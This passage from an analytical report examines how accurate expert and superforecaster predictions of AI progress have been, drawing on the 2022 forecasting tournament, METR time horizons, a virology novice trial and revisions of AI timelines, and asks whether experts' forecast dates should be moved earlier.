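- a plot of the answers, so that readers can see any camps, with the results for each professional group;
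- the results of the other common formulas, and of the main formula with the highest and the lowest answer left out;
- for dates and scores, the combined distribution, the range of the experts' medians, and how much of the variance lies between experts;
- what evidence the experts had in common, and how strong they thought the evidence was on each side.

For the five experts, the summary might read:

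Five experts gave probabilities of 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 60%. We had decided in advance to combine their answers by taking the mean, which is 17.6%. The median is 5%. Without the highest answer, the mean would be 7%. The two highest answers came from experts who think AI will soon make up for beginners' lack of laboratory skill, which the other three doubt.

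## How accurate expert forecasts of AI abilities have been

Organisers can score only the forecasts whose dates have arrived. For AI, those are mostly short-range forecasts made since 2022, and many were too low. A common reaction is that experts expect AI to progress more slowly than it does, so planners should move the experts' forecast dates earlier.

### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 superforecasters and domain experts took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers. On four questions about AI, both groups had given the actual outcome less than a 50% chance.

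| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
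| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups misjudged how fast language models would improve, and this one error led to all four surprises. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for all four results, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500. If the questions were perfectly dependent, the chance of all four would equal the chance of the least likely one, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. Because better language models raised all four results together, the right figures are probably much closer to the second pair.

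The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they did not underestimate new technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $3.50 from experts and $4.50 from superforecasters. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters.

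Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public was far less accurate, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

Although the two groups tied overall, the superforecasters expected less change than the experts in every example above. This made them less accurate on AI, where a lot changed, and more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where little did. An organiser who picks superforecasters for a question about AI because of their overall record may be picking people who expect little change.

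Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or figures that change slowly. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

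### The panel's forecasts about mathematics and code

Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts on the monthly panel estimated the probability that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (the question's wording is in LEAP, 2025). According to Murphy and colleagues, the median expert gave 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

It took one year. OpenAI set its agents to work on the open Millennium problems at the start of September 2026. On 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started, they resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's account, quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, adds that turning the proof into a form a computer could check took another 17 hours.

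A 20% chance by 2030 implies a chance of only 4% or 5% in the first year if the yearly rate is steady. The implied first-year chance may have been even lower, because the panel's forecasts suggest a rising rate. Going from 20% to 60% over the following decade takes about 7% a year. The median expert missed badly, though the quarter of experts who gave at least 81% by 2040 missed by less.

The phrase "substantially assist" made a "yes" easier. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) describes the result as the joint work of mathematicians and AI models, which is enough to meet that wording. A Metaculus question (2024) sets a higher standard, because the AI has to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal has to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of that before 2030. OpenAI's announcement does not settle the Metaculus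 question, and the society's description of the work as joint is a reason to answer "no".

The panel's coding forecast proved wrong even sooner. In late 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Because the question counts the best score so far, the 2026 result will be at least 33%, the level experts had forecast for 2030.

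A reader commented under the institute's post that the test set had only 15 problems. When the panel answered, the top four models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. With so few problems, luck can change the score a lot. A model that solves 20% of such problems in the long run would get five or more out of 15 about one time in six. A model with a long-run rate of 14%, the median forecast, would do so about one time in 20. The experts' forecasts were probably too low, but the score doesn't show that AI made five years of progress in a few weeks.

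### The time-horizon forecast

In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long METR's longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. This horizon is the length of task that an AI agent completes four times in five. The median expert said 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. All three groups started from METR's figure at the time, 1.5 hours. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert had forecast an increase of 1.9 hours by the end of the year, and 1.6 hours of that increase occurred before the survey closed.

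The panel's forecast looks like an extension of the old trend. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts METR's historical doubling time at about 210 days and the 2025 doubling time at about 135 days. These figures are for the 50% horizon, but METR finds very similar trends for both horizons. At the historical pace, 1.5 hours in late April grows to 3.5 hours by the end of December, almost exactly the panel's forecast. At the 2025 pace, it grows to 5.6 hours. Starting from the May result, even the historical pace gives 6.8 hours by then.

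Panellists also forecast when the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. They had all seen a horizon of 1.5 hours, which would reach 8 hours in September 2027 at the historical pace. The median expert therefore expected progress to slow a great deal, though it had been speeding up.

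The current time horizon is harder to measure because the models have become too capable for the existing tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since 8 May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, came on 20 November and added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In it, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. An outside estimate, extrapolated from scores on a different index, puts the 80% horizon on 1 September at 26.7 hours, nearly eight times the panel's forecast for December. Naam (2026) quotes this estimate in order to attack it in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

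People who follow the measure closely also underestimated progress. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent progress looked faster. By early March, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative, with ten months of the year left. Cotra based this judgement on where the trend was heading, since no model had yet passed 24 hours, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

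Two reanalyses test how far such numbers can be trusted as outcomes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that kind would affect the 1.5 hours and the 3.1 hours alike, so it matters little for scoring the panel, though it matters a lot to anyone who takes 3.1 hours literally. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A jump from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from 1.5 to 3.1 hours is above that range, so it represents a real gain in difficulty.

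### The survey on the Active Site trial

All the forecasting errors about AI so far were on computer-based tests of models. When forecasters predicted how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory, most overestimated it.

While Active Site ran its trial of beginners in 2025, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what percentage of the beginners in each group would complete all three core tasks.

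| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median biosecurity expert's forecasts were between the superforecasters' and the virologists'. The typical respondent expected AI to more than double the success rate, but AI made no detectable difference. The virologists, who knew the work best, made the largest errors for both groups of beginners, overestimating the success rate by 23 percentage points for those without AI and 35 points for those with it. About two-thirds of the larger error therefore came from overestimating how often beginners succeed without AI.

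The ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists. No test found a statistically significant difference between the groups, though their order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of random resamples. The ranking does fit the pattern from the tournament, since the superforecasters again expected the least change, and this time little changed.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts. On the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 26 lowered their probability, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small change seems reasonable, because the trial tested models from mid-2025, while the question was about 2028 and included laboratory accidents, which can happen without any help from AI.

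Forecasts about the beginners moved much further. Respondents had expected 27% of people with AI to succeed in 2025. Now the median forecast for an identical trial with newer models was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the forecasts for 2026 were between 6% and 7.5%, a narrow range given that chance alone would typically move the result by about 3 percentage points in a trial of 77 people with a true success rate of 7%. The respondents may also have overcorrected, because the 2025 trial was too small to rule out a doubling of the success rate and they were forecasting for models several generations newer. A repeat of the trial would test this, and Parry and colleagues say they want to compare its results with these forecasts.

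### Forecasters who changed their dates

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published several revisions of its forecast dates, with reasons. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described very fast progress from 2025 to 2027 and included many numerical predictions. In the group's own assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the measured quantities had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By July, further data had raised this to about 75%.

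Its dates nevertheless moved earlier during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could replace all of a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that METR's time horizons had been growing faster than the group had assumed. The other was that Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had cut the horizon that such an AI would need from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one. This second reason is a judgement about what the threshold means, which data on time horizons could not have supplied. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They acknowledged that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does, and began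 using other evidence as well.

The large revision came on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They forecast when there would be a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November, they all thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

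Lifland and colleagues' main reason was a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have surprised it, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in the fastest version of their model.

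They then forecast the date again in several ways. Simple extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also ran their existing model and kept only the simulated histories in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026. The median date in those histories was February 2027. Keeping only histories that also had a speed-up of 1.2 in May gave later dates, because growth in those histories was less steep.

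Filtering a model like this gives a sound conditional probability if the model is right. But the model had assigned these histories a very low probability, and the surprise is evidence that something in the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but could not reach strong conclusions. The revision also depends heavily on one estimate that outsiders cannot check, because METR heavily redacted its published report. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, there is much less reason for the new dates.

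Still, the forecasters said what they had believed, what surprised them and how much it changed their views, so a reader who doubts the METR estimate can see roughly which part of the forecast to discount. Nobody can score the new dates yet, so we don't know whether these informed people were right to change their minds.

### Whether to move experts' dates earlier

The argument for correcting experts' dates has several premises:

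1. Experts' forecasts of AI abilities have been too slow.
2. There have been enough separate misses to show a lasting tendency.
3. The tendency applies to the ability in question.
4. It will hold over longer periods, and experts have not already allowed for it.
5. Its size is known well enough to say how far to move the dates.

Experts have clearly underestimated AI progress on computer-based tests since 2022. In addition to the cases above, biosecurity experts expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a written test after 2030, but a model could already do it in 2025. The exceptions come from people who took very fast progress seriously. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, and ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that the 50% horizon might reach 8 hours by August 2025, which it didn't. Experts have not always underestimated AI progress, though. The RAND panel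 of 1964 expected a machine to beat most people on IQ tests by 1990, which was too early.

Several misses with the same cause are weaker evidence that experts are too slow in their forecasts than the same number of independent misses. Suppose a planner starts with even odds between two views. On the first, experts are well calibrated, so events they give a 20% chance happen 20% of the time. On the second, they expect progress to be too slow, and such events happen half the time. Each independent surprise multiplies the odds in favour of the second view by $0.5/0.2 = 2.5$. Four of them multiply the odds by 39 and raise its probability to 97.5%. If all four had the same cause, they count as one, and the probability rises only to 71%. Most of the misses about AI come from the same few years and the same run of better language models, so the right probability is probably nearer 71% than a simple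 count suggests.

Checking forecasts before their deadlines also exaggerates how much experts underestimate AI progress. A forecast about whether something will happen by 2030 can prove too low in 2026, but it can't prove too high until 2030. Suppose experts correctly give each of ten independent events a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If one happens in 2026, it is the only one with a known outcome, and the experts appear to have greatly underestimated its chance. The Millennium Prize forecast has this problem. The coding and time-horizon forecasts do too, because the best result so far can only go up. Even with perfect forecasters, the true answer should be above the median forecast half the time. The evidence against the panel is how early AI passed its medians, and by how much.

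For an AI directing beginners in a laboratory, the weakest premise is that the tendency applies to the ability in question. The only direct check on laboratory work is the Active Site survey, where the error went the other way. Even on computer work, AI performs differently outside benchmarks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in one area. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

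Naam's comparison is the most striking. The extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours is 133 times OpenAI's own estimate for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Agents with a 12-minute horizon can still finish nearly half of all tasks that take hours, because 80% success is a much harder standard than 46%. That standard may be unfair, since no AI can reach 80% if more than a fifth of real tasks are impossible as set. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one of three objections. The gap is so large that it is unlikely to be only an artefact, but it probably overstates how far benchmarks mislead.

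The Active Site survey does not show that experts' dates for laboratory abilities are too early, either. Respondents misjudged how much the models of 2025 would help, which is an error about AI's present level, whereas the benchmark forecasts were wrong about its pace of improvement. If an expert overrates today's AI and underrates how fast it is improving, the two errors partly cancel and the date might be about right by accident. Correcting only the pace would then make the date less accurate.

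The tournament offers little help in judging whether this tendency will last over longer periods, or whether experts have already allowed for it. Participants' accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-range accuracy is limited evidence about whose long-term views to trust. That is fair, but the result doesn't show whether accurate short-range forecasters are also accurate over eight years, because it compares their accuracy only with their beliefs. The first real evidence on that will come from the next set of questions, which resolves in 2030. One of them is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

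A short-range trend may also change. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would delay later milestones unless AI's contribution to research offset the slowdown. By November they thought that contribution was already large.

Experts have a mixed record of correcting for their past errors. The panel made its low time-horizon forecast months after its coding forecast had proved too low, so its members had not learned enough from the earlier error. The AI Futures Project, however, moved its dates by more than a year in three months. A planner who applied a correction based on the 2025 forecasts to the project's November dates would be counting the same evidence twice.

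Past forecasting errors suggest different corrections to an expert's dates, and the record doesn't show which of these errors a forecast of a laboratory ability would resemble. Suppose that in December 2026 an expert gives 2033, seven years away, as the median date for the first successful beginner-team trial. METR's horizon grew about 1.6 times as fast in 2025 as the historical trend that the panel's forecast resembles, and dividing seven years by 1.6 gives the spring of 2031. Measured progress ran at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and dividing by 0.75 gives 2036. The coding forecast implies that a level expected in five years can arrive in weeks, which is no use as a correction.

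So a fixed shift isn't justified, at least for this ability. The case is better for the test of diagnosing faults from photographs, which a model takes alone at a computer. For that test, the organiser can print an extrapolation of past scores beside the experts' median, since extrapolation was at least as accurate as the participants in the tournament. For the full trial, it makes more sense to show experts the record between the two rounds, including the Active Site survey and the benchmark misses, and ask them to revise their own dates. An expert who then moves from 2033 to 2030 can explain why, and others can dispute the reason.
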